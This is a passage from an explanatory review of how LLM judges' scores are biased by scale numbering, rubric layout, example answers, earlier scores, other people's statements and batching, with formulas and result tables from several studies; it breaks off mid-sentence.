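Models from the same family tend to favour the same digits, so Fujinuma used a small model to correct a larger one. The method, contrastive decoding, gives each possible score *y* the value

log *p*<sub>main</sub>(*y*) − *λ* log *p*<sub>assistant</sub>(*y*),

where *p*<sub>main</sub> is the probability that the judge assigns to the score, *p*<sub>assistant</sub> is the smaller model's probability, and *λ* sets the strength of the correction. The score with the highest value wins.

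Suppose the judge assigns 50% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, while the small model assigns 64% and 16%. With *λ* = 0.5, the formula amounts to dividing the judge's probability by the square root of the small model's. This treats the small model's strong preference for 4 as a habit rather than as evidence about the answer. The 4 gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and the 5 gets 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, so the answer receives a 5.

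The method helped most where the numbering had most reduced the correlation. On the scale from 2 to 6, it raised the correlation for Qwen 14B from 0.313 to 0.426. But it lowered the correlation for Llama 8B on the scales from 0 to 4 and 3 to 7, whichever assistant Fujinuma used, and for Qwen 7B on the scale from 1 to 5. The confidence intervals mostly extend 0.02 to 0.05 in either direction, so many of the smaller differences could be chance.

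A good assistant model has the same scoring tendencies as the judge but performs poorly at the task itself. Llama 1B was nearly useless as a judge, with an average correlation of 0.001, yet it was a better assistant than Llama 3B. When Qwen 7B assisted Qwen 14B on the scale from 1 to 5, the correlation dropped to 0.282 because the formula also subtracted what Qwen 7B had judged correctly.

Fujinuma used human ratings of a tenth of the articles to set the strength of the correction by contrastive decoding. Someone with such ratings could instead use them to choose the best scale. Without the correction, Qwen 14B did as well on the scale from 1 to 5 as it did with the correction, and Llama 8B did slightly better on its best scale than either corrected version did on any scale. The main benefit of contrastive decoding is therefore protection against a badly chosen scale.

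### Measuring preferences with random numbers

A second method measures a model's digit preferences when there is nothing to judge. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked models for a random whole number within the range of the scale. They averaged the probabilities over 10 wordings of the request and compared the result, *P*<sub>random</sub>, with the uniform distribution *U*, in which every number is equally likely:

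*B*(*y*) = log *U*(*y*) − log *P*<sub>random</sub>(*y*).

When the model grades a text, the method adds *λB*(*y*) to each score's logit, the raw value that the model converts into a probability. On a five-point scale, *U* is 20% for each number. If the model picks 5 as its random number 40% of the time and 3 10% of the time, a correction with *λ* = 1 halves the weight of a 5 and doubles the weight of a 3. The model then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

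The five models tested had different preferences. Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus favoured the highest numbers, Gemma 2 9B favoured both ends, and Qwen 2.5 14B and Mistral 7B often favoured 1. The preferences also changed with the range and when the researchers put the grading instructions before the request for a random number. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the five judges' scores and human ratings:

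| Task | No correction | Random numbers | Random numbers after task instructions | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.156 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.628 |

Contextual calibration, an older method, measures the model's preferences by having it grade an empty input such as "N/A". It did better than random numbers on two of the four tasks. The large gain on sentence similarity comes mostly from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average for the other four models rose only from 0.75 to 0.78.

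On the helpfulness task, four of the five models gave most answers a 3 out of 4, although people gave a 4 more often. But the models rarely chose 3 when picking random numbers, so the correction made 3s even more likely. A model can therefore favor different numbers when it picks at random than when it grades. When Asato and colleagues raised the limit on *λ*, the strength of the correction, from 1 to 10, the correlation for summaries with task instructions fell from 0.380 to 0.314, because the best value for the items used for tuning was not the best for the rest.

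### When 1 means excellent

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, turned the scale round, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant "very poor", and left the criteria unchanged. They converted each reversed score back with

*s′* = (lowest + highest) − *s*,

which is 6 − *s* on a five-point scale. A judge that follows the descriptions should give an excellent answer a 5 on the normal scale and a 1 on the reversed one, and that 1 converts back to a 5.

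Even with settings meant to remove randomness, judges do not always repeat their own scores. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal version twice and subtracted:

deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run.

Agreement here means exactly the same score after conversion. These are the results for three judges on SummEval:

| Judge | Two normal runs agree | Normal and reversed runs agree | Deficit (percentage points) |
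|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |

Most of GPT-5.4's disagreement also occurs when the prompt stays the same, while Gemma almost always gives the same scores unless the scale is reversed. Without subtracting this baseline disagreement, the two models would seem equally sensitive to reversal.

The deficit was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks. The exception was GPT-5.4, which had no deficit on JudgeBench, a test of whether judges recognise correct answers. In 25 combinations, the deficit exceeded 2 percentage points and its confidence interval was entirely above zero. The largest deficit, 33.3 points, was Gemma's on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations graded from 1 to 10, where exact agreement is harder because there are more scores.

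The deficit measures how often scores change but not by how much, since a move from 4 to 3 counts the same as a move from 5 to 1. On BiGGen-Bench, a test of varied language model abilities, reversing the scale changed which system came first for two of the seven judges.

A reversed scale is also unusual, because high scores normally mean good work, so a judge might understand the answer and the rubric but write the wrong number. Kim and colleagues checked whether such mistakes were random by running the reversed version twice with GPT-4o mini. The two runs agreed on 86.6% of the scores, compared with 65.0% agreement between the normal and reversed scales. Reversal therefore changed the scores systematically, but the test doesn't show whether the judge assessed the answers differently or consistently misused the numbers.

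Six of the seven judges were least affected when rating a summary's consistency with its source and most affected when rating its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that numbers matter less when the judge can check an answer against something. They present this only as a hypothesis because safety was among the most affected categories on BiGGen-Bench, despite its fairly explicit criteria.

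### Averaging both directions

An evaluator can run both versions and average the converted scores. Averaging removes a bias only if, after conversion, the bias is the same size in both versions but opposite in direction. For example, if an answer deserves a 3 and the judge always writes a number half a point too high, the normal scale gives 3.5 and the reversed one gives 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, so the average is correct. But if the judge ignores the reversal and gives an excellent answer a 5 both times, the second 5 converts to a 1 and the average is 3, even though the normal scale alone gave the right score.

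Averaging the scores from a normal run and a reversed run improved agreement with human ratings over a single normal run in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark. On benchmarks that test whether the judge prefers the right answer, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations. However, averaging any two runs can reduce random error and break ties, so Kim and colleagues also compared this mixed average with the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs. The mixed average was not clearly better than both in any of the 20 combinations they tested.

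On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known preference, Gemma's mixed average was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than two normal runs but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed runs, a difference well within chance. The reversed prompt alone worked about as well as the mix, so the gain over normal runs does not show that opposite biases cancelled. Running both directions helps check whether a conclusion depends on the direction of the scale, but there is little evidence that averaging them makes scores more accurate than repeating the better prompt.

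### Rubric order and the names of the scores

Smaller changes to a rubric can also alter scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, listed the descriptions of the scores from 5 to 1 or in random order, instead of from 1 to 5. In other versions, they replaced the numbers with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v. The table gives the flip rate on BiGGen-Bench, counting any change from the score under the ordinary prompt:

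| Judge | 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% |

These figures overstate the effect of the prompts, because Li and colleagues did not measure how often a score changes when the same prompt runs twice. In Kim and colleagues' tests, rerunning the same prompt changed between 2% and 36% of scores, depending on the judge and benchmark. The high rates for Qwen3 8B could mean that it is more sensitive to the rubric's layout or that it is less consistent in general.

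When GPT-4o's score changed, the change was usually small, about 1.2 points on average. The model's correlation with human ratings stayed between 0.56 and 0.60 under all these prompts. So a layout can change a fifth of the individual scores and hardly affect how well the judge orders the answers overall.

Li and colleagues recommend trying descending rubrics or letter grades and advise against random order, but the evidence for this is weak. On the two benchmarks with human ratings, descending order raised GPT-4o's correlation with those ratings, but so did random order. The best format also differed between judges. Including a scored reference answer in the prompt changed more scores than most of these layouts did.

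### How long should the scale be?

Girrbach and colleagues' LLM judges gave fewer tied ratings on a longer scale, and a longer scale can weaken the frequency effect in people. But studies comparing scales for LLM judges have found different lengths to work best. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest agreement between judges and people on a scale from 0 to 5. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's data, errors were smaller on the scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 than on the two seven-point scales.

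Some of that advantage comes from rounding. The human reference is an average of 10 or 15 ratings, so it is often a fraction such as 4.4. A judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 can get no closer to 4.4 than 4, while a judge using a scale from 0 to 100 can come within 0.03 points. If the fractions are spread evenly, even a perfect judge on the seven-point scale would have an average error of 0.25 points. The observed difference between the two scales was only 0.07 to 0.08 points, so it does not show that judges assess sentences better on a longer scale.

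The numbering of a scale and its length also tend to change together. A scale from 0 to 5 has a zero and one more step than a scale from 1 to 5, so comparing them cannot show whether the zero or the extra step affects ratings. Fujinuma's four scales avoid this problem because they all have five steps, but only small models used them.

### Small average bias, large exceptions

Across all 240 designs for sentiment and toxicity, Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges differed from the human average by 0.11 points on the 1-to-7 scale. Errors on individual sentences were larger, averaging 0.49 points, because overly high and overly low ratings cancel out in the overall mean. On toxicity, the judges were much closer to people than two widely used classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective, which underrated it by 1.03 and 0.82 points.

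Changing only the scale could move a judge's toxicity bias by up to 0.93 points, but that shift was due to the scale from −3 to 3. Without that scale, the largest shift was 0.29 points and the average shift fell from 0.19 to 0.07. Changing only the model could move the bias by up to 0.53 points. For these judges, the choice among the other scales therefore mattered less than the choice of model, but a scale that did not fit the concept, such as −3 to 3 for toxicity, could matter more.

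Even modest shifts can change which judge looks best. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three on the seven-point sentiment scales but between eighth and tenth on the scale from 0 to 100. Averaging three judges that used different models, and whose prompts and scales could also differ, reduced the average bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. Averaging three scales with a single model reduced the toxicity bias by 25%, but by less than 5% without the centred scale.

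Judges can also make different kinds of mistakes while their overall performance stays similar. In a separate task, the same 10 models decided whether answers to 600 difficult exam questions were correct, and they were shown the right answer. They were 96.5% accurate on average, and less reasoning hardly affected accuracy. With the shortest prompt, 81% of their errors were wrong answers they accepted, compared with 52% with the longest. The accuracy figure may be too high, because the models' own majority verdict determined the reference label for 553 of the questions.

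These results look far better than Fujinuma's, partly because the two studies measured different things. A judge that gives every summary a 3 has no bias if the human average is 3, but it cannot rank the summaries, so low bias is compatible with low correlations. However, Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges also ordered the sentences well, so there must be a real difference in performance.

Fujinuma used models with at most 14 billion parameters, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff used recent reasoning models. Their sentences were also easier to tell apart, because the researchers had generated them to cover several levels of toxicity or sentiment. The coherence of a summary is harder to judge, and when the right rating is unclear, a judge may default more to the digits it tends to output.

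In the reversal tests, the Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters had larger deficits than the one with 27 billion on four of the five benchmarks, so size alone does not guarantee stability. Reversal is a harsher test than changing a 1–7 scale to a 0–100 scale, because it contradicts the usual meaning of a high score. No study has given the same judges both the easy sentences and the harder summaries on all these scales, so the separate effects of model, task and numbering are unknown.

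## Example answers and earlier scores as anchors

An evaluator can describe a 4 in words or show the rater an answer that deserves a 4. The example gives raters with different standards a common reference point for that score. But it also becomes part of the context, so raters may give scores closer to the example's or judge other answers by contrast with it. An earlier score alone is less useful because it doesn't show what an answer with that score looks like.

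Even an irrelevant number can move a judgment. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, recount a classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after the 10 and 45% after the 65. A simple model treats the final judgment as a weighted average,

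*r* = (1 − *v*)*u* + *va*,

where *u* is the judgment without the anchor, *a* is the anchor and *v* is the anchor's weight. Anchors 55 points apart moved the estimates by 20 points, so *v* was about 0.36. For a random number it should be zero.

In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler argue that comparing something with an anchor brings certain information to mind, and that judgments move towards the anchor because this information is then easier to retrieve. In one of their studies, judgments moved away from the anchor instead (contrast), because the information did not fit the final judgment and the two things being judged were different enough. According to the chapter *Anchoring effect*, estimates typically move towards the anchor even when people deliberately try to resist it.

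### Anchors at the ends and beyond

In *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* (1958), Sherif, Taub and Hovland varied the distance between an anchor and the items being rated. Six students lifted weights of 55 to 141 grams and rated each from 1 to 6. In nine further sessions, they lifted an anchor weight before each item, and the experimenter told them to call the anchor a 6. The anchor weighed 141 grams in one session and more in the others, up to 347 grams.

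The students' ratings rose with the 141-gram anchor, but fell and covered less of the scale with much heavier anchors. The pattern was similar for light anchors in two smaller experiments, with four and three people. Anchors at or just below the lightest item lowered the ratings, and much lighter ones raised them.

The range principle explains the effect of the remote anchors. If 55 grams is rated 1 and 347 grams is rated 6, the heaviest item, at 141 grams, lies only 29% of the way up the range and should be rated about 2.5. But the principle can't explain why the 141-gram anchor raised ratings, since that anchor left the range unchanged. The frequency principle can't explain it either, because lifting the heaviest item more often should lower the relative rank of the others. Perhaps the students gave a 6 to any weight that felt close to the anchor.

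The low ratings with the 347-gram anchor may not have been mistakes, because the experimenter had redefined a 6, and 141 grams is not heavy by the new standard. Evaluators of AI outputs and designers of MUSHRA tests face a similar trade-off. Showing a disastrous answer as an example of a 1 helps keep the bottom of the scale fixed from one test to the next, but much of the scale goes unused if every answer in the current test is decent.

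If the evaluator doesn't define the top of the scale, raters have to imagine it. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* describes a study in which people repeatedly contracted a muscle as hard as they could and rated their effort. Participants gave higher ratings when the researchers tied the top of the scale to a specific exercise than when participants chose the top themselves, although their heart rates and the forces they produced were similar. People who choose for themselves usually think of the greatest effort they have experienced or can imagine, which may be greater than the effort of the specified exercise.

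Reference anchors do not remove the influence of the other items either. In *Persistence of context effects after training and with intensity references* (2008), four groups rated sweetness. One group had extensive training, one had a reference sample in each test, one had both and one had neither. Despite the training and the references, ratings of a sample still shifted away from the sweetness of the other samples.

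### Which examples help an LLM judge?

Sherif and colleagues did not test an anchor in the middle of the range. The compression model introduced earlier suggests what examples at different positions could teach a judge. Suppose two judges each preserve 40% of the real differences on a scale from 1 to 10, but one pulls its scores towards 5 and the other towards 8.5:

| Score the example deserves | Score from the judge centred on 5 | Score from the judge centred on 8.5 |
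|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 6.6 | 8.7 |

The first judge already scores the middle example correctly, so that example would not reveal its compression. The generous judge is only 0.3 points off on the high example, which would therefore reveal little of its error. Examples at both ends expose either problem, and a middle one can show whether the steps between them are even.

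In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), Llama models tended to overrate interview answers. Giving them only high-scoring examples reinforced this tendency, and giving them only low-scoring ones left the top of the scale undefined. One example each from the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles worked better. For one interview question, these three examples raised agreement with the reference scores from 0.215 to 0.363 on quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With four or more examples, performance got worse and the scores drifted towards the last example's score.

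In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), models graded several sample essays and learned the correct grade after each guess. A fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay helped, but choosing examples similar to the essay being graded or retrieving a range of examples did not. The sample essays were ordered from best to worst, and the models' grades skewed low, possibly another case of the last example having too much influence.

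In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) added a single scored example to a prompt that asked GPT-5.4 to score four responses separately from 1 to 10. The judge counted as correct if it gave the best response the highest score. Its accuracy was 71.7% without an example, 72.4% with a good one and 73.8% with a bad one, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. An example from an unrelated category worked as well as the good one. When the researchers averaged eight scores per response, the bad example added only 0.2 percentage points.

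This test could not show the main benefit of a reference anchor. All four responses to a question were scored beside the same example, so a correction that raised or lowered all four scores equally would not change the winner. The example's score also came from a model, not a person, so the judge could not learn a human standard from it.

Exam grading tests this more directly because the size of the error matters. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), two worked examples per question reduced Qwen3-Coder's average error from 4.50 to 3.34 points on one exam and from 11.12 to 5.84 on another. Gemini Flash-Lite's error fell by only about 0.3 points. The scores on these examples also came from another language model, but that model was one of the two graders that agreed most closely.

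Together, these results favour a small set of examples that spans the scale. None of the studies isolates the effect of the middle example.

### The score attached to a reference answer

Li and colleagues became interested in scoring bias after they added an example answer with a score of 4 to the prompt for judging a financial advice assistant, and the scores of unrelated answers shifted. They then tested reference answers with scores from 1 to 5 on two benchmarks. The references with a score of 5 came with the benchmarks, and language models wrote the others.

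When the reference answer was worth 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 judges tended to give scores close to it. A reference worth 5 had no such obvious effect. It changed between 35% and 49% of scores compared with having no reference, but it generally produced the best agreement with human ratings. With a reference worth 5, GPT-4o's correlation with those ratings rose from 0.57 to 0.60 on one benchmark and from 0.55 to 0.63 on the other, although a majority vote over three runs may account for part of that gain. A high flip rate (the share of scores that change) is therefore not always a bad sign, because a flip can correct a wrong score.

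Li and colleagues recommend using references that deserve full marks. These may help because they show the judge what a correct answer contains, while a flawed reference shows only one way to go wrong. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the score itself, because references with different scores also differed in content and partly in origin. Showing the same reference with different scores would isolate it. A pull towards 5 would also be hard to notice in DeepSeek-V3, which gave more than half of the answers a 5 even when it saw no reference.

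### An earlier score in the prompt

When an AI system revises its work until a judge accepts it, the judge's prompt may still contain the score of an earlier version. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how such scores affect eight judges, using 20 fixed texts: five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five factual answers. The judges rated each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass.

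One version of the prompt contained no history. A second called the text a revision, and a third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text. The table compares the third version with the first:

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
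|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

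Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though for two of them the drop was tiny. The effect on pass rates depended on how many scores were close to the pass mark, so Gemma's pass rate fell more than DeepSeek-R1's even though its average score fell much less. The shift was smallest for code reviews, at 0.05 points on average, and largest for factual answers, at 0.34, so having facts to check did not prevent it. A ceiling effect cannot explain the drop, because scores also fell for texts that had scored between 3 and 4.5 without any history.

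The cause is less clear. All the earlier scores were below the pass mark, and the researchers had selected texts that would typically score between 3 and 5. Scores would fall if judges moved towards the number they saw or if they became stricter with any text that had failed before. Showing judges high earlier scores would separate the two explanations, but the researchers left these out because accepted texts do not come back for revision in the workflow they were imitating.

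The revision framing may also have contributed. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt gave the attempt number and earlier score. Nearly a third of the drop therefore occurred with the revision framing alone, and the rest could be due to the attempt number, the earlier score, or both.

For the same text, an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9 on the probability that GPT-4.1's rating would begin with a 4 or a 5. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the presence of the history mattered more than the size of the earlier score. But looking only at the first digit misses changes such as 4.2 to 4.5, and for a summary that GPT-4.1 also rated, each extra point in the earlier score raised the rating by 0.27 points.

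That result is close to what the weighted-average model predicts. The summary scored 4.25 without history, and the earlier scores averaged 2.48. With *v* = 0.27, the rating should fall by 0.48 points, and it fell by 0.43.

The researchers tried two remedies on this summary. One prompt told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion step by step, and the other warned it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes:

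| Prompt | Rating without history | Rating with history | Change | Effect of one extra point in the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Neither remedy reduced the total drop, and step-by-step analysis made it larger. The warning removed the influence of the earlier score's size but not the penalty for having a history. The warning also raised the rating in both conditions, so the summary passed even when its history was shown. A test on a single text cannot show whether either remedy works in general.

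The warning did help in a test with categories. GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three compliance classes, and the researchers compared its labels with human ones. When the prompt included a wrong earlier label, accuracy on 219 messages fell from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the prompt included the wrong label. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help.

### Several attributes in one prompt

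When an LLM judge scores several attributes in one response, its earlier scores are in its context as it generates the later ones. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

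This does not prove that the first score caused the second, because GPT-4 may have formed one overall impression and used it for both, as raters of people and essays also do (the halo effect). The human correlation may also be low because people gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, which leaves little variation to correlate. In a second experiment that tested the order directly, GPT-3.5's agreement with experts on coherence was 0.400 when it scored coherence first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 last. This suggests a small carry-over effect.

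Later work supports scoring attributes separately. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had language models score Brazilian school essays on five competencies. Good essays tend to do well on all five, so a high correlation between the scores does not by itself show a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the part of each score explained by the essay's overall quality and the judge's strictness, then correlated what was left. Scoring each competency in a separate call reduced the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also takes its main results for LLM judges from judging one criterion at a time, to avoid such effects.

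But the halo effect may be no worse in LLM judges than in people. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that it was larger in the judges than in some trained human raters, but the two groups scored different essays with different rubrics. When judges and people scored the same English essays on the same traits, the median correlation for the judges was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other. For the human raters, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because these values change a lot with the statistical model.

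Examples could strengthen the halo effect. In the Austrian study, each sample essay had the same grade on all four dimensions, which might teach a model that the four grades should match.

### Other people's answers

When several AI agents discuss a question, the judge may see the discussion as well as the final answer. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, separated the discussion's effect on the answer from its effect on the judge. An agent answered a question, read statements attributed to six named people, and answered again. The statements were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. Judges then rated the same second answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, with and without the statements in view.

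The researchers estimated a coefficient *γ* for each judge. A positive value means that seeing the statements raised ratings when all six people were right and lowered them when all six were wrong. A negative value means the reverse.

| Judge | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | ARC-Challenge (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
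| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.17 | – | – |

The coefficients are in log-odds, not rating points. A coefficient of 0.64 multiplies the odds of a rating above any given level by *e*<sup>0.64</sup>, or about 1.9, when all the statements are right, and divides them by the same factor when all are wrong. The coefficients for the two GPT judges come from separate analyses, so their sizes are not directly comparable with the others.

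The direction matters because wrong statements also made the answers worse. On TruthfulQA, an automatic classifier's average probability that an answer supported the false claim rose from 14% with no statements to 33% when all six were wrong. If the judge sees the discussion, a positive *γ* makes this damage look larger and a negative one makes it look smaller.

A positive *γ* does not necessarily mean that a judge conforms to the group, because the model does not account for whether the answer agrees with the statements. A negative *γ* is not always a fault, since a judge should lower its rating if correct statements help it notice an error in the answer. Guerra and colleagues show that the ratings changed, but not whether they became more accurate.

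### When is the context evidence?

An anchor can deserve some weight if it contains information about the output that the judge lacks. Suppose a judge's own rating and an earlier score are both unbiased estimates of the same quality, with independent errors. The most accurate weighted average gives the earlier score a weight of

*v* = *σ*<sub>J</sub>² / (*σ*<sub>J</sub>² + *σ*<sub>A</sub>²),

where *σ*<sub>J</sub> and *σ*<sub>A</sub> are the typical errors of the judge and the earlier score. If these are 1 and 2 points, the best weight is 0.2. A random score deserves none, but the judges in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment had no way of knowing that the scores were random.

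Some deference could be reasonable for the marketing messages. Without seeing earlier labels, GPT-4.1 correctly classified 76% of the messages that an older classifier had got right and 22% of those it had got wrong. Overall, GPT-4.1 was correct on 215 of 441 messages (49%), compared with 50% for the older classifier, so the older labels were about as reliable as GPT-4.1's own judgment. The experiment showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels, so it measured the harm from deferring to them but not the benefit of deferring to correct ones.

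Showing a judge an earlier score can defeat the purpose of a second rating, even when that score is useful. If the second judge has seen the first judge's score, their agreement is weaker confirmation. After a revision, the earlier score describes a different version of the text. A judge who gives that score a weight of 0.2 would report a real improvement of 2 points as 1.6.

A known correct answer is more likely to serve as evidence. Without one in the prompt, the four open-weight judges in Guerra and colleagues' study rated correct answers 3.91 on average and wrong ones 2.32. With one, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap grew from 1.59 to 3.30 points. The correct answer being rated was the same as the one in the prompt, so the judge only had to notice the match. The drop in ratings for wrong answers is therefore more convincing than the rise for correct ones.

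Other people's statements are weaker evidence, and their value depends on how much those people know and whether they reached their views independently. If six people repeat one source, the last five add little. But sometimes the discussion is part of what the evaluator wants to judge. A judge must see a false consensus to tell whether an agent resisted it, and must see a reviewer's complaint, though not the reviewer's score, to tell whether a revision fixed the problem.

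Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge could rate the answer alone first and then report whether the discussion changes its rating. The difference between the two ratings would show the discussion's effect, but the evaluator would still need answers of known quality to tell whether the rating changed in the right direction.

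## Other items in the same session or prompt

An LLM judge that receives each output in a fresh prompt has no access to the earlier ones, whereas a listener can remember them. If Cooper and Yamagishi had used such a judge, system G would have scored the same among 11 systems as among 187, apart from random variation between runs.

Other items in a test set can directly influence an LLM judge only if some of them are in its prompt. This happens when the evaluator grades several items in one prompt, adds scored examples from the set, or grades items one after another in the same chat, where earlier items remain in the context. The evaluator can also introduce the influence indirectly, for instance by rewriting the rubric because nearly every answer scored a 9.

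### Order effects in people

People's ratings depend on the order of the items as well as on which items are in the set. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Scholer and colleagues in which assessors judged how relevant documents were to a search query. Assessors who saw irrelevant documents first gave later documents higher ratings than assessors who first saw moderately or highly relevant ones. This contrast effect is called threshold priming, because the early documents seem to set the standard for the later ones.

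People who make a series of yes-or-no decisions also tend to avoid streaks. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue documented this in 2016 for asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, and linked it to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely to come next.

Threshold priming and streak avoidance both make a rejection more likely after an acceptance. In threshold priming, a good previous item makes the current one look worse. In streak avoidance, the judge reacts to the previous verdict, regardless of the item's quality. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary decision records, because good items mostly get positive verdicts. With an LLM judge, researchers can separate them by editing the earlier verdicts while leaving the items unchanged.

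If every annotator sees the items in the same order, they all share the resulting bias. Giving each annotator a separate random order turns most of that bias into noise, which averages out across annotators.

### The same items in different batches

Batching saves money because the prompt states the instructions once for many items. It also assumes that a judge's verdict on one item does not depend on the others. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested this assumption with 2,000 items for each of three tasks:

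- **Harm:** the judge rated social media comments on a five-level scale. The decision was whether a comment reached the level for insults or harassment aimed at a person.
- **Grading:** the judge marked short science answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct. The decision was whether the answer was correct.
- **Stars:** the judge guessed from the text of a review how many stars the customer had given. The decision was whether the review had at least four.

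Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded every item alone, and then in three random divisions of the 2,000 items into batches of 25. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling could not change a verdict. As baselines, Xie and Alanwar renamed the items' labels, reworded the instructions, and ran the same prompts one at a time to measure numerical noise. The table shows the share of decisions that changed with new random batches, next to the largest change from any baseline:

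| Judge | Harm: new batches | Harm: baseline | Grading: new batches | Grading: baseline | Stars: new batches | Stars: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 13.3% | 4.6% | 12.9% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.5% | 6.2% | 11.7% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.0% | 4.4% | 10.7% | 4.2% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 15.7% | 5.9% | 21.7% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| GLM-4 9B | 16.2% | 6.5% | 15.6% | 8.0% | 2.9% | 1.3% |

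One student wrote, correctly, that an organism's optimum condition lies in its range of tolerance. Qwen3 4B marked the answer correct when grading it alone, partially correct in two random batches, and correct in a third. It assigned each verdict a probability of at least 85%, so its confidence did not indicate that the verdict could change with the batch.

The usual accuracy checks would hardly have noticed. Xie and Alanwar used AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one (or a correct answer above an incorrect one). Batching changed it by between −0.033 and +0.010. Accuracy can stay the same while decisions change because the judge makes different mistakes. If *e*<sub>A</sub> and *e*<sub>B</sub> are the error rates in two sets of batches and *e*<sub>AB</sub> is the share of items that the judge gets wrong in both, then

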